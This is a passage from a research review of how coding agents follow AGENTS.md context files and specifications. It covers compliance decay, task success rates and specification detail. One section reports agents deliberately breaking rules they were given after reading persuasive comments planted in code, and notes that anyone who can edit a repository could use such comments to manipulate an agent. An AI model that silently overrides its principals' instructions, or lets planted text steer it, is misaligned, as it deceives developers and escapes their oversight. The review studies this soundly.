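| Position of the rule | Five positions, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradictory instruction in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the features had a statistically detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is strongest for length (about 10 to 1) and contradiction (about 19 to 1). For the other two features, the experiment could have missed differences of less than about six percentage points. Within the range of file lengths tested, a growing file doesn't seem to make an agent neglect a rule, but McMillan didn't test files of thousands of lines, which some repositories have.

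The task affected compliance more than any feature of the file did. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when they built an analytics page, but only 45.1% when they restructured an existing sidebar. The sidebar task was the only one that consisted mainly of changing existing code, so it most resembles a later iteration. But the two tasks differed in many other ways, and McMillan warns against concluding that agents follow rules less well when they modify code.

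Agents rarely followed the rule throughout a long session. Of the 1,150 sessions that used Sonnet 4.6 and a context file on the main project, 756 had at least one function without the comment. At most 82 of these were on the two smallest tasks, based on the results for those tasks. On the three larger tasks, which averaged 15 to 17.5 functions, the agent therefore left the comment out of one or more functions in at least 674 of 690 sessions.

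### How compliance changed during a session

McMillan estimates that each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average, multiplying them by 0.944 (95% confidence interval 0.937 to 0.951). The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a function has the comment.

Suppose that compliance is 90% for the first function, which gives odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. By the tenth function, nine steps later, the odds are

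9 × 0.944⁹ ≈ 5.4,

and the probability is 5.4/6.4, or about 84%. By the twentieth, it is about 75%. If the probability itself fell by 5.6% with each function, it would be only 54% by the tenth, so the distinction between odds and probability matters.

The actual decline wasn't this steady. It differed between tasks and between kinds of file, as these results for interface components show:

| Task | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
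|---|---|---|---|
| Build an analytics page | 98% | 66% | 14% |
| Restructure a sidebar | 66% | 35% | 24% |
| Add a login system | 90% | 55% | 84% |

In the login task, compliance fell and then recovered, leaving the overall trend flat. Compliance stayed high throughout in files that defined whole pages and layouts. An average over all functions therefore depends partly on what the agent wrote early or late.

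In sessions where the agent broke the rule, it first left out the comment at the fourth function (median). It still complied 55.0% of the time after that, so it hadn't simply lost the rule. The agent may have left out later comments because it was copying its own functions that lacked them, much as the agents in earlier research on goal drift continued patterns in their context, but McMillan didn't test any mechanism.

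The decline also appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second codebase. But McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data, so it needs independent replication. The experiment provides little evidence about sessions in which a developer sends several requests, or about new sessions that reload the file and inherit partly compliant code. Agents could also follow a rule that requires judgment at a different rate from one that requires a fixed comment.

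### Some instructions always followed, others never

Voria and colleagues studied many more kinds of instruction, using real changes by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. They linked each agent's commits to the version of the context file in force at the time. For every instruction that left evidence in the files, a language model wrote ten candidate scripts to check compliance, along with ten pairs of test examples. The team kept a script if it passed at least two examples and another script agreed with it closely enough.

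This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one commit. Agents followed 54.4% of these 2,053 instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in only some. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but very few individual instructions had a rate close to that.

The split is partly due to small samples. The median instruction had only three relevant commits, and 26.3% had just one, which can only give a rate of 0% or 100%. But 86.2% of instructions with at least five relevant commits were also at one extreme or the other.

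Faulty scripts are a more serious problem. Of the 94 scripts that the researchers checked by hand, only 67 (71.3%) correctly implemented their instruction. Faulty scripts commonly treated an example in the context file as a requirement, which could make every commit fail. Others counted a commit as compliant whenever they found no violation, even if it contained nothing relevant. Both errors can give the same wrong answer for every commit, so they may exaggerate the split as well as shift the average.

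A script that only passes or fails each commit can also hide partial compliance. In McMillan's longer sessions, agents usually followed the rule in some functions and broke it in others, so a check that required the comment in every function would have failed almost all of these sessions. Voria and colleagues may have classified some instructions as never followed even though agents followed them most of the time.

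The compliance rate was 63.6% for instructions about implementation details and 49.2% for those about testing. This was the only difference between categories that remained significant when the team excluded instructions with little evidence. Copilot's commits had a higher compliance rate than Claude Code's (66.0% compared with 52.2%), but the two agents' context files contained different instructions. An agent that follows one instruction in a file won't necessarily follow another.

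### Does the file help the agent complete tasks?

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' success rates with and without context files. The study ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code. An agent succeeded if its change passed all the tests for the task.

The researchers used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from popular Python repositories, none of which had a context file, so the agents generated their own. CTXBENCH, which the researchers built, has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had already added context files.

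| Benchmark | Context file | Average change in success rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | Generated by an agent | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| CTXBENCH | Generated by an agent | −2% | 0.37 |
| CTXBENCH | Supplied by developers | +2.4% | 0.21 |

A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the file had no effect. None of these *p*-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but a small benefit or harm is still possible. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (*p* = 0.038), which is a reason not to rely on an agent's automatic summary of a repository.

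The generated files increased average costs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH. But Voria and colleagues report that Lulla and colleagues (2026) found AGENTS.md was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% less token use.

In a smaller experiment, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the agent received the context. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 evaluated runs:

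| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri's confidence bounds put any difference between conditions below 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. These bounds are weaker evidence than they seem, because most tasks were so easy or so hard that the agent got the same result every time. In a simulation of the 17-task design, even a true difference of 30 points was detected only 57% of the time. Detecting a difference of 10 points with 80% reliability would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

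Together, the two experiments make a large general benefit unlikely, but neither rules out a modest one. Both tested single tasks that started from the developers' code, so they can't show whether a context file prevents a program from drifting over many edits.

### How an agent can obey a file without solving more tasks

Disobedience doesn't explain the results of Gloaguen and colleagues. Agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention `uv` are more likely to need it, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the file caused the difference. But agents also used more repository-specific tools with the file than when the researchers removed it.

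The files led agents to run more tests and to search and read more of the repository, which helps explain the higher cost. This extra work often had little effect on the result. Repository overviews, for example, didn't help agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. The agents could already navigate the repository by searching.

Missing information wasn't the main obstacle in Khatri's experiment either. Khatri examined failures in which the agent nearly passed. One task required the agent to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure instead. A general guide to the repository wouldn't have supplied the required design. When Khatri reran two such tasks, adding AGENTS.md never turned a consistent failure into a success.

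The task descriptions may also have left little for the context file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues rewrote the CTXBENCH tasks to include precise specifications, since many original descriptions were too vague to test. A context file might help more when the request is underspecified and the agent would otherwise have to guess.

An instruction can also serve a purpose that success rates don't measure. After accounting for differences between tasks, McMillan found no detectable relationship between adding the `// @tracked` comment and passing the task's tests. This is unsurprising because the comment doesn't change what the program does, and a ban on third-party packages may not either. So an unchanged success rate doesn't show that the file failed to prevent task drift.

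A file can also improve how an agent works without changing the outcome. The AGENTS.md in one of Khatri's repositories included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and the average duration fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comparison covers only a few tasks, and Khatri treats it as exploratory.

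### When a rule conflicts with security or privacy

McMillan's contradictory instruction was about comments inside functions, which matter little to most people. Conflicts with a model's trained values can have a much larger effect.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each model ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and received 12 requests in random order. AGENTS.md contained a rule that favoured one value over another:

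| Conflict | Rule against privacy or security | Opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utility and privacy | Send user records without anonymising them | Anonymise every record |
| Convenience and security | Put test account passwords in the source code | Keep passwords out of the source code |
| Efficiency and security | Rely on an earlier login check | Check the login again before each sensitive operation |

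In some runs, the code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a notice about legal compliance. The team ran every combination ten times per model and searched the agent's code for patterns that showed whether it had followed the rule. They also used a second model to check for signs that violations were deliberate.

GPT-5 mini showed the clearest asymmetry. Without pressure, it almost never broke the rule that required sending raw user records, but it broke that rule almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. It almost never broke the opposite rule, even under pressure. In the efficiency test with pressure, its violation rate rose over the session and reached 100% by the ninth request.

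Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule without pressure, but pressure made it drift towards privacy and away from putting passwords in the code. It drifted little in the efficiency test. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception to the general pattern, as it mostly resisted pressure towards security but deliberately broke the privacy rule in response to comments that raw data was more useful.

Violations also tended to increase as the session went on, especially under pressure. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end are unlikely to have caused this. But agents saw more of the persuasive comments as they worked, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of repeated arguments. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on causes is limited. Some apparent violations without pressure may have been ordinary mistakes, since the second model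 detected no sign that they were deliberate.

### What this means for the author of a rule

More detailed wording may not resolve such a conflict. The files in this experiment used strong language such as "MUST" and gave examples for each of the 12 modules. The file that required raw data cited a legal agreement that authorised using that data, but GPT-5 mini broke the rule under pressure. Saebo and colleagues didn't compare these files with shorter or vaguer ones, so the detailed wording may have helped somewhat.

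Breaking an instruction can be better than following it. A developer who copied an old instruction to put passwords in source code might be glad that the agent refused. Such an instruction might also come from an attacker who has gained access to the repository.

But an agent often can't tell whether the rule or the argument against it is legitimate. The passwords might belong to harmless test accounts, or the legal agreement might be genuine. The objection in the comment might be false. Saebo and colleagues warn that anyone able to edit the code could invent a security concern to make an agent ignore valid instructions.

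An agent that finds such a conflict should usually stop and tell the developer. The experiment didn't count refusals as violations, so in every recorded violation the agent wrote code that broke the rule. If the developer doesn't know about the change, this is task drift even if the code is safer.

A rule's author can sometimes remove the conflict. If automated tests need passwords, for example, the author can instruct the agent to load them from a secrets manager instead of writing them in the code. If the conflict is unavoidable, the author can name in the file the person who may approve an exception and instruct the agent to ask before continuing. Saebo and colleagues didn't test whether agents would follow such an instruction.

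The author also needs to check later edits. In the efficiency test, the second model found no deliberate violations by GPT-5 mini on the first request under pressure but found them in every run by the ninth. A developer who reviewed only the first few changes could have concluded that the rule was working.

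## Do module-level and micro-level specifications give better results?

Context files mostly tell an agent how to work on a project. Module-level and micro-level specifications describe the program the agent should write, so they can rule out wrong code more directly. In most experiments, agents given these specifications passed more tests than agents given only a general description. But in nearly all of these experiments, agents wrote each program only once, and the largest gains came from specifications based on finished programs.

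### Rebuilding programs from different specifications

Golatkar and colleagues tested skeletons, the code-like structural specifications in their theorems, by having agents rebuild existing programs. They generated several kinds of specification from a working program, then hid the program. The agent received a general description of the task and one specification, and wrote the whole program again. The agent's score was the share of evaluation tests that the new program passed.

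The experiments used four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2. The programs were 35 problems from a benchmark the paper calls SCBench, 13 Python libraries in the team's own SDDBench, and 20 programs from ProgramBench. The team illustrates the kinds of specification with a module that lends library books:

| Kind of specification | What it might contain |
|---|---|
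| Concrete behaviours | If the library has 5 copies of "poems" and lends 2, a query returns 3 |
| Generalised behaviours | Lending *k* of *q* available copies leaves *q* − *k* |
| Function stubs | The class `Library`, its stored data, and the signature `lend(title: str, copies: int) -> bool` |
| Local contracts | The stubs, plus: if `lend` returns `False`, it leaves every count unchanged |
| Global invariants | The stubs and contracts, plus: available and lent copies always add up to the number owned |

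Concrete and generalised behaviours describe only what a user of the module can observe. Function stubs are mostly module-level, local contracts add micro-level statements, and global invariants set conditions that several functions must jointly maintain.

| Programs | Baseline pass rate | With the best structural specification |
|---|---|---|
| SCBench | 71.7% | 89.2% |
| SDDBench | 29.0% | 74.2% |
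| ProgramBench | 64.0% | 73.7% |

On SCBench and SDDBench, behavioural specifications raised scores by at most 9.4 percentage points over the task description alone, even when they included a suite of tests. On ProgramBench, agents could also run the original program on any input they chose, with or without a skeleton. The skeleton still helped, which supports the argument that an agent with unlimited access to a program's outputs may not know which inputs to try.

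Most of the gain on SDDBench seems to come from the module-level part of the specification, since function stubs alone reached 66.4%. But the stubs weren't purely module-level, because they included a signature and a short description for every function. On ProgramBench, local contracts raised the pass rate to 70.9%, and adding global invariants raised it further to 73.7%.

On nine of the programs, the best code-like specification also did better than an architecture document in ordinary prose. The team tried five versions of the prose document, each longer than the last, and the final one described the interface and behaviour of every file. The pass rate rose from 61% with the task description alone to 71% with the longest document on SCBench, and from 40.1% to 52.8% on SDDBench, while the input grew four to seven times longer.

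Skeletons helped the smaller model most. With global invariants, Luna passed 90% of the tests on SCBench, up from 67%, and 79.5% on SDDBench, up from 21.1%. These rates were within 5.0 to 8.2 points of Sol's best results, at about a fifteenth and a twenty-sixth of the cost. These costs exclude generating the specification, which may be the most expensive part for a developer who has to write it by hand.

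Adding correct but overly detailed contracts to the best skeleton lowered the pass rate, especially for smaller models.

### The advantage of a finished program

The researchers generated both the structural and the behavioural specifications from finished programs, so no developer in these experiments wrote a skeleton for a program that didn't exist yet. This probably overstates the benefit of structural specifications more than that of behavioural ones, because developers often know what a program should do before they know the best way to divide it up.

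Golatkar and colleagues give the example of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. Many of its rules for selecting part of an array follow from one decision about how arrays refer to memory. A skeleton generated from NumPy would contain that decision, but a developer starting from an idea would have to discover it. The measured gains therefore show how much a good skeleton can help, but not how often a developer would write one.

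Writing a faithful specification may be harder than writing the code. *SWE-Proof* (Golatkar et al., 2026), a study of formally verified fixes to real repositories, found that writing faithful specifications was the main difficulty.

Structural specifications also contained more information than behavioural ones. A local contract describes what a function does as well as where it belongs, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of smaller units from the benefit of knowing more about each one. In another comparison, *From Vibe to Spec* (He and colleagues, 2026) found benefits from structured pseudocode and from module-level inputs, according to Golatkar and colleagues.

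Part of the gain on SDDBench may come from the names a skeleton supplies. If a library's tests call a function by name, a correct function with a different name will fail them. The task description already covers the public interface, which limits this effect. It is less of a concern on SCBench, where the original tasks specify commands and outputs but leave internal names to the agent.

### One build rather than many edits

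In SCBench (SlopCodeBench), agents normally extend their own code over a series of checkpoints. For their main experiments, Golatkar and colleagues instead had the agent rebuild only the final state of each program, in one attempt. The rise from 71.7% to 89.2% therefore applies to first builds and isn't direct evidence about task drift over repeated edits.

The same limit applies to the results on erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions that are already complex. Structural specifications reduced erosion by an average of 24.7% compared with the task description alone. On SCBench, erosion was 0.66 with the task description alone, 0.56 with function stubs and up to 0.73 with behavioural specifications. On SDDBench, the corresponding figures were 0.41, 0.24 and 0.43.

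This result isn't surprising, because a skeleton that divides the program into small functions gives the agent less opportunity to write one huge function. The result shows that the program starts in better condition, but not that it deteriorates more slowly. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiment, prompts about code quality also reduced initial erosion, but the code still got worse over later checkpoints.

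Golatkar and colleagues came closest to studying repeated edits when they tested repair over eight rounds, using Sol on the 20 ProgramBench tasks. After each round, they showed the agent new failing tests and started a fresh conversation with its existing code. In one condition, the agent also wrote and maintained a skeleton.

By the eighth round, agents with a skeleton had made 32% fewer calls to the original program and their code had lower erosion, but their error rates were similar to those of agents without one. This may be because a skeleton the agent writes itself is less useful than one generated from a correct program, or because the failing tests supplied much of the same information. The requirements also stayed fixed, so the experiment didn't test whether a skeleton protects old features while the agent adds new ones.

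### A skeleton that made little difference

*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from giving coding agents a skeleton of the repository along with written requirements. Its tasks are based on 58 open-source repositories in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go and C++. In one version, Codex and Claude Code received the requirements and an empty folder. In the other, they also received the skeleton, which contained the repository's folders, files, public interfaces, type declarations and build configuration.

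Adding the skeleton didn't consistently improve overall results and made some measures worse. Programs that built successfully usually passed a high proportion of their tests, but few passed all of them. Yang and colleagues point to build configuration, dependencies and integrating files as the main obstacles.

This could help explain the difference from Golatkar and colleagues' results. SDDBench contains only Python libraries, while PolyCodeEval includes languages in which a single mismatch between files can prevent the whole program from compiling. The best skeletons in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments also contained contracts and invariants, not just interfaces. But contracts can't be the whole explanation, because stubs without them produced a large gain on SDDBench.

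The experiments used different programs, agents and kinds of skeleton, so they don't directly contradict each other. But PolyCodeEval shows that a correct structure alone, even one taken from a finished repository, may not help an agent produce a working repository.

### Smaller specifications and smaller jobs

PolyCodeEval also tested smaller jobs. The best methods produced fully correct code for 71.7% of individual functions and 76.7% of files, but only 31.0% of repositories. An agent that writes one function has less to write, fewer opportunities to fail, and the rest of a working repository around it, so the higher scores don't necessarily favour working at a finer level.

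An older experiment has a similar problem. In *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications*, Yellin (2025) used o3-mini to build parts of a restaurant application from a written specification. Each part was a microservice, a small program that other programs contact over a network. The model wrote either a whole service at once or the code for one type of request at a time, such as adding or deleting a dish.

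For the service that manages dishes, the first attempt passed 23.6% of tests when the model wrote the whole service and an average of 48.5% when it wrote one request type at a time. For the service that manages ratings, the figures were 10.8% and 33.3%.

The second comparison is misleading because Yellin gives every request type equal weight. The ratings service had eight tests: four for creating a rating, three for reading one and one for updating one. The model always passed the update test and always failed the other seven. Averaging the three request types gives 33.3%, but the share of tests passed was only

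1/8 = 12.5%,

hardly better than the whole service. The same correction leaves the result for dishes at about 50%, so the gain there remains.

The prompts for single requests also contained extra information, including the name of the database collection and a ready-made way to check a user's identity. Yellin then inserted the new code into a correct version of the service, so a fault in one request couldn't make the others fail. The experiment suggests that smaller jobs are easier, but it didn't isolate the effect of a finer specification.

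### More detail about a single class

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) varied the level of detail in specifications while keeping the code the same size. It used 51 tasks from ClassEval, a benchmark in which models write Python classes (units of code that combine data with the functions that use it). It specified each task at four levels of detail, from full descriptions to bare function signatures.

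At each level, a single agent wrote the whole class. In a second condition, two agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's work. Their instructions gave them opposed habits: one always stored data in lists, and the other in dictionaries, which look up values by name. A script then joined the two halves. These are the average shares of tests passed with Claude Sonnet 4:

| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
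|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Function signatures only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Both conditions lost about 33 points between the most and least detailed versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern over three repeated runs, falling from 86.6% to 55.2% with one agent and from 61.1% to 25.4% with two.

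Chacón Sartori emphasises the step from full to simplified descriptions, where the text stops naming data structures. For example, an instruction to add an item to the `job_listings` list becomes "Publish positions". But with two agents, removing the examples caused larger drops than simplifying the descriptions did. The drops were 15.2 points versus 6.5 with Sonnet, and 24.4 versus 4.9 with Haiku.

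An example can show the exact form of the stored data and the result. In one task, the examples show a dictionary of students, with each one's name, grade, major and courses. Two agents that see these examples are more likely to choose the same data structure. Examples also resemble tests, so some of the benefit may come from showing the agent what the tests will check.

The experiment varied the specifications' level of detail but not their granularity, since every version described the same functions one by one. Both models date from 2025, and no agent edited the finished class again. The results support writing more detailed micro-level specifications for a first build, but don't show whether a micro-level specification is better than an equally detailed module-level one.

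### Why the two agents did worse

Two agents scored 25.5 to 38.8 points below one agent across the four levels and two models. Part of this gap arose because only the single agent saw the constructor, the function that sets up the class's data.

Chacón Sartori ran another experiment on 50 tasks to separate the causes. When both conditions included the constructor, the average gap fell to 15.7 points. He attributes the remaining gap to the difficulty of coordinating independent work. But the two agents still had instructions to use lists and dictionaries, even when the constructor called for something else. Without a control in which two agents have no opposing instructions, the experiment can't show how much of the gap would remain in ordinary use.

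A recovery experiment on 53 tasks tested whether better information could repair the mismatch. Two agents first wrote their halves from bare signatures, and then a third agent tried to combine them:

| What the third agent received with the code | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bare signatures | 52.7% |
| Bare signatures and a report of conflicts | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and a report of conflicts | 82.3% |

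A single agent with the full specification scored 88.3%, so giving the third agent the full specification recovered all the loss. The conflict report didn't help because it showed where the halves conflicted but not which was right. In the student example, the third agent passed 14 of 31 tests with bare signatures, 2 when it also had the conflict report, and 30 with the full specification.

However, the third agent may not have repaired anything. The full specification describes the whole class, so the agent could have ignored both halves and rewritten the class, which would produce a score close to the single agent's. There is also an unexplained discrepancy between joining the halves without a third agent in this experiment, which gave 0.0%, and in the main comparison, which gave 24.6%.

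Repeated editing is a similar problem in that the agent in a later session doesn't have the earlier agent's reasons for using a list. But it can read the existing code, whereas the two agents couldn't read each other's. So the large losses in the main experiment probably overstate the harm from vague specifications when sessions follow one another.

### Specifications that people wrote themselves

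Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested specifications without a finished program to copy from. They gave each of 72 people who had studied requirements engineering one of two Python tasks, either suggesting times for a meeting or checking whether limited resources could satisfy a set of requests. Everyone used GPT-4o through ChatGPT rather than a coding agent.

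The participants worked at one of three levels of explicitness, with 24 people at each:

- **No required specification:** participants prompted the model however they liked.
- **Basic template:** they first wrote down the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions.
- **Full template:** they also had to state what must always be true, what must never happen, how to handle edge cases and how to choose between equally valid results.

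Their programs then faced 33 hidden tests. The average number of failures was 21.54 without a required specification, 19.67 with the basic template and 11.38 with the full one. These are the shares of tests failed in each category:

| Kind of failure | No specification | Basic template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | 76.5% | 71.1% | 51.4% |
| Broken invariant | 92.7% | 85.4% | 31.5% |
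| Unsupported assumption | 58.3% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Mishandled edge case | 48.2% | 47.9% | 31.0% |
| Wrong choice between valid results | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The full template reduced broken invariants most. A basic structure helped little except with choices between valid results, which were already rarely a problem. Adding headings to a specification therefore isn't enough if the text leaves out the rules that determine correct behaviour.

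The groups differed overall by a statistically significant amount. In a model that adjusted for the task, the full template was associated with about half as many failures, but this was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.205). Only one of the 72 participants passed every test.

Onagh and Nayebi caution that their results reflect the process of writing a specification as well as its text. Filling in the full template made participants think about problems they might otherwise have missed. The template's headings also closely matched the categories of hidden tests, and some of those tests relied on plausible rules that the task description didn't state. A developer whose program fails in ways the headings don't cover might gain less from the same template.

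Participants also had to convey their specifications to the model in their prompts. Those with the full template mentioned 60% of their specified elements, compared with 45% for those with the basic template. A coding agent that loads a specification file would receive all of it, though it might not follow every line.

Writing more explicit specifications also changed how participants judged their programs. After the first version, those without a specification overestimated their pass rate by 22.8 percentage points, while those with the full template underestimated it by 22.2. The full template removed the overconfidence but left the estimates about as inaccurate.

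The participants then made one change to their programs. In the meeting task, for example, no Friday meeting could start after 15:00. Previously passing tests failed in two of the 24 programs without a specification, two with the basic template and four with the full one. The share of passing tests lost was 0.58%, 2.38% and 0.70%, respectively.

Onagh and Nayebi suggest that full specifications make such failures more common but less severe. This is true only compared with the basic template, because participants without a specification had the fewest affected programs and the smallest losses. Only eight programs were affected in total, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Participants also had to update their specifications along with their code, so the model could have been following an old rule if they missed an update.

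## How much detail is enough, and when does more do harm?

In most first-build experiments, agents given more detail passed more tests, although overly detailed contracts lowered the scores of smaller models. Losses are larger when a specification adds requirements about how to build the program, sets dozens of rules, or contains a general rule that conflicts with a specific request.

### One interface, up to three structural requirements

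In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service under increasingly strict rules about its structure. The service stores articles, comments and user profiles. A machine-readable description of about 500 lines defined its 19 operations, down to the status code of each response. Every version of the task used this description and the same 291 automated checks of the service's behaviour.

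The researchers varied three structural requirements:

- **Architecture:** the code must have four layers in separate directories, each depending only on the layer below.
- **Database:** the service must use PostgreSQL in some tasks and SQLite in others.
- **Object-relational mapper (ORM):** the code must reach the database through a named library that represents its rows as objects.

Each task also named one of eight web frameworks, the libraries that handle requests. Ten combinations of requirements across eight frameworks made 80 tasks, all starting from an empty folder. Agents attempted each task three times, and a run that broke a structural requirement scored zero. These are the average shares of checks passed by the eight configurations that exceeded 50% without extra requirements:

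| Model and harness | No extra requirements | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
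| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |

Scores fell by an average of 30 percentage points, or 40% of the original score, from no extra requirements to all three. MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 attempted only 16 of the tasks, so each of their scores comes from 12 runs.

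Some requirements lowered scores more than others. In pairs of tasks that differed by a single requirement, requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the layered architecture by 9.1. The two ORMs had no clear effect (−1.5 and −0.6, with standard errors above 2). GPT-5.2 scored higher with an ORM, which Dente and colleagues attribute to a clearer instruction about how to access the data.

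A requirement can help by settling a question, or hurt by giving the agent more to build. For example, a service could keep its articles in memory and still pass every check, unless a database is required, in which case the agent has to create tables and write correct queries. As requirements accumulated, the average input per run rose from about 1.0 million tokens to 3.1 million.

Agents mostly obeyed the structural rules. Breaking one was the main cause of only 1% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failed runs and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28. About 71% of each model's failures were logic errors, in which the server ran but behaved incorrectly. Scores may have fallen more because the required program was harder to write than because the specification was longer. Leaving PostgreSQL out of the specification would not help a developer who needs it, even if the resulting service worked.

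The content of a single line could also matter as much as the number of lines. Average scores across three models and both harnesses ranged from 18.5% with the Hono framework to 51.4% with Express. Every task named exactly one framework, so the 33-point difference didn't come from more detail.

Another 20 tasks tested changes to existing code. The researchers removed features from five working repositories that already had layers, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and asked agents to restore them. GPT-5.2 did best, passing every check in 55% of runs with OpenHands. These tasks had no version without this structure, so they can't show how much difficulty it caused. Each task involved only one round of changes.

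### More requirements, not more time

The researchers gave every agent all its requirements at the start and compared separate builds with different numbers of requirements. They didn't measure compliance as a session went on, but the word "decay" has led to the misunderstanding that they did. AI Productivity's *AI Coding Agents Drift From Your Specs the Longer They Run* presents the finding as rules that disappear from an agent's behaviour after hours of work. The Dispatch's *LLM Agents Break Under Constraint Drift in Real Codebases* (2026) similarly describes agents that follow the rules at first, "then quietly stop".

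Compliance does decline over time in other experiments. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* reports that, in 4,416 trials across 12 models, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The proposed explanation is that obeying a requirement leaves examples in the conversation for the model to continue, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves none. For the rate limiter, a model might therefore follow "use the caller's `now`" for longer than "never read the system clock", though nobody has tested this pair.

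The remedy depends on the cause. If the agent fails because it has too many requirements, the developer can remove some or divide the work. If compliance declines over a session, starting a new session or repeating a reminder may help more.

### How many rules a model can follow at once

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested this with short essays. Each prompt contained 10 to 160 rules that a script could check, such as a word-count range, an exact closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. The test covered five models, with 160 responses from each model at every number of rules. These are the shares of responses that satisfied every rule:

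| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable because each extra rule is another chance to fail. If Sonnet 5 had stayed as reliable on each rule as it was with ten, and its errors were independent, it would have satisfied all 40 in 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of responses. The actual figure was 23.8%, so adding rules also made it less reliable on each one. However, the rules in this test could interfere with each other, because a long list of required words is hard to fit into an essay of limited length.

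Formatting the rules as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table made no consistent difference, apart from a severe problem with prose and tables in Gemini. Adding headings to a list of 80 rules therefore won't make up for its length.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimates how many rules a model can follow at a chosen level of accuracy. Given rules for replacing particular words in a meaningless text, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when the text contained as many words to replace as possible. So the number of rules that apply at once matters as well as the length of the list. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) tested seven models by the same method and found that all of them followed rules less reliably further down the list.

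These limits don't translate directly into a maximum length for a specification. A coding agent can work on one function at a time, run tests and return to a rule it missed. McMillan found no detectable effect from lengthening a context file to 500 lines, but that experiment scored only one rule. A long specification may cause little trouble if few of its statements apply to any one edit. This is an argument for giving each module its own document, which the agent loads only when it works on that module, although the essay tests can't show how much this would help.

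The effect of rules can also depend on how they combine, not only on how many there are. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that requirements about output format, persona and urgency that did no harm individually caused large losses together in some models. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to this effect, and o3-mini did better with a required output format.

### Stricter security guidance and the stated task

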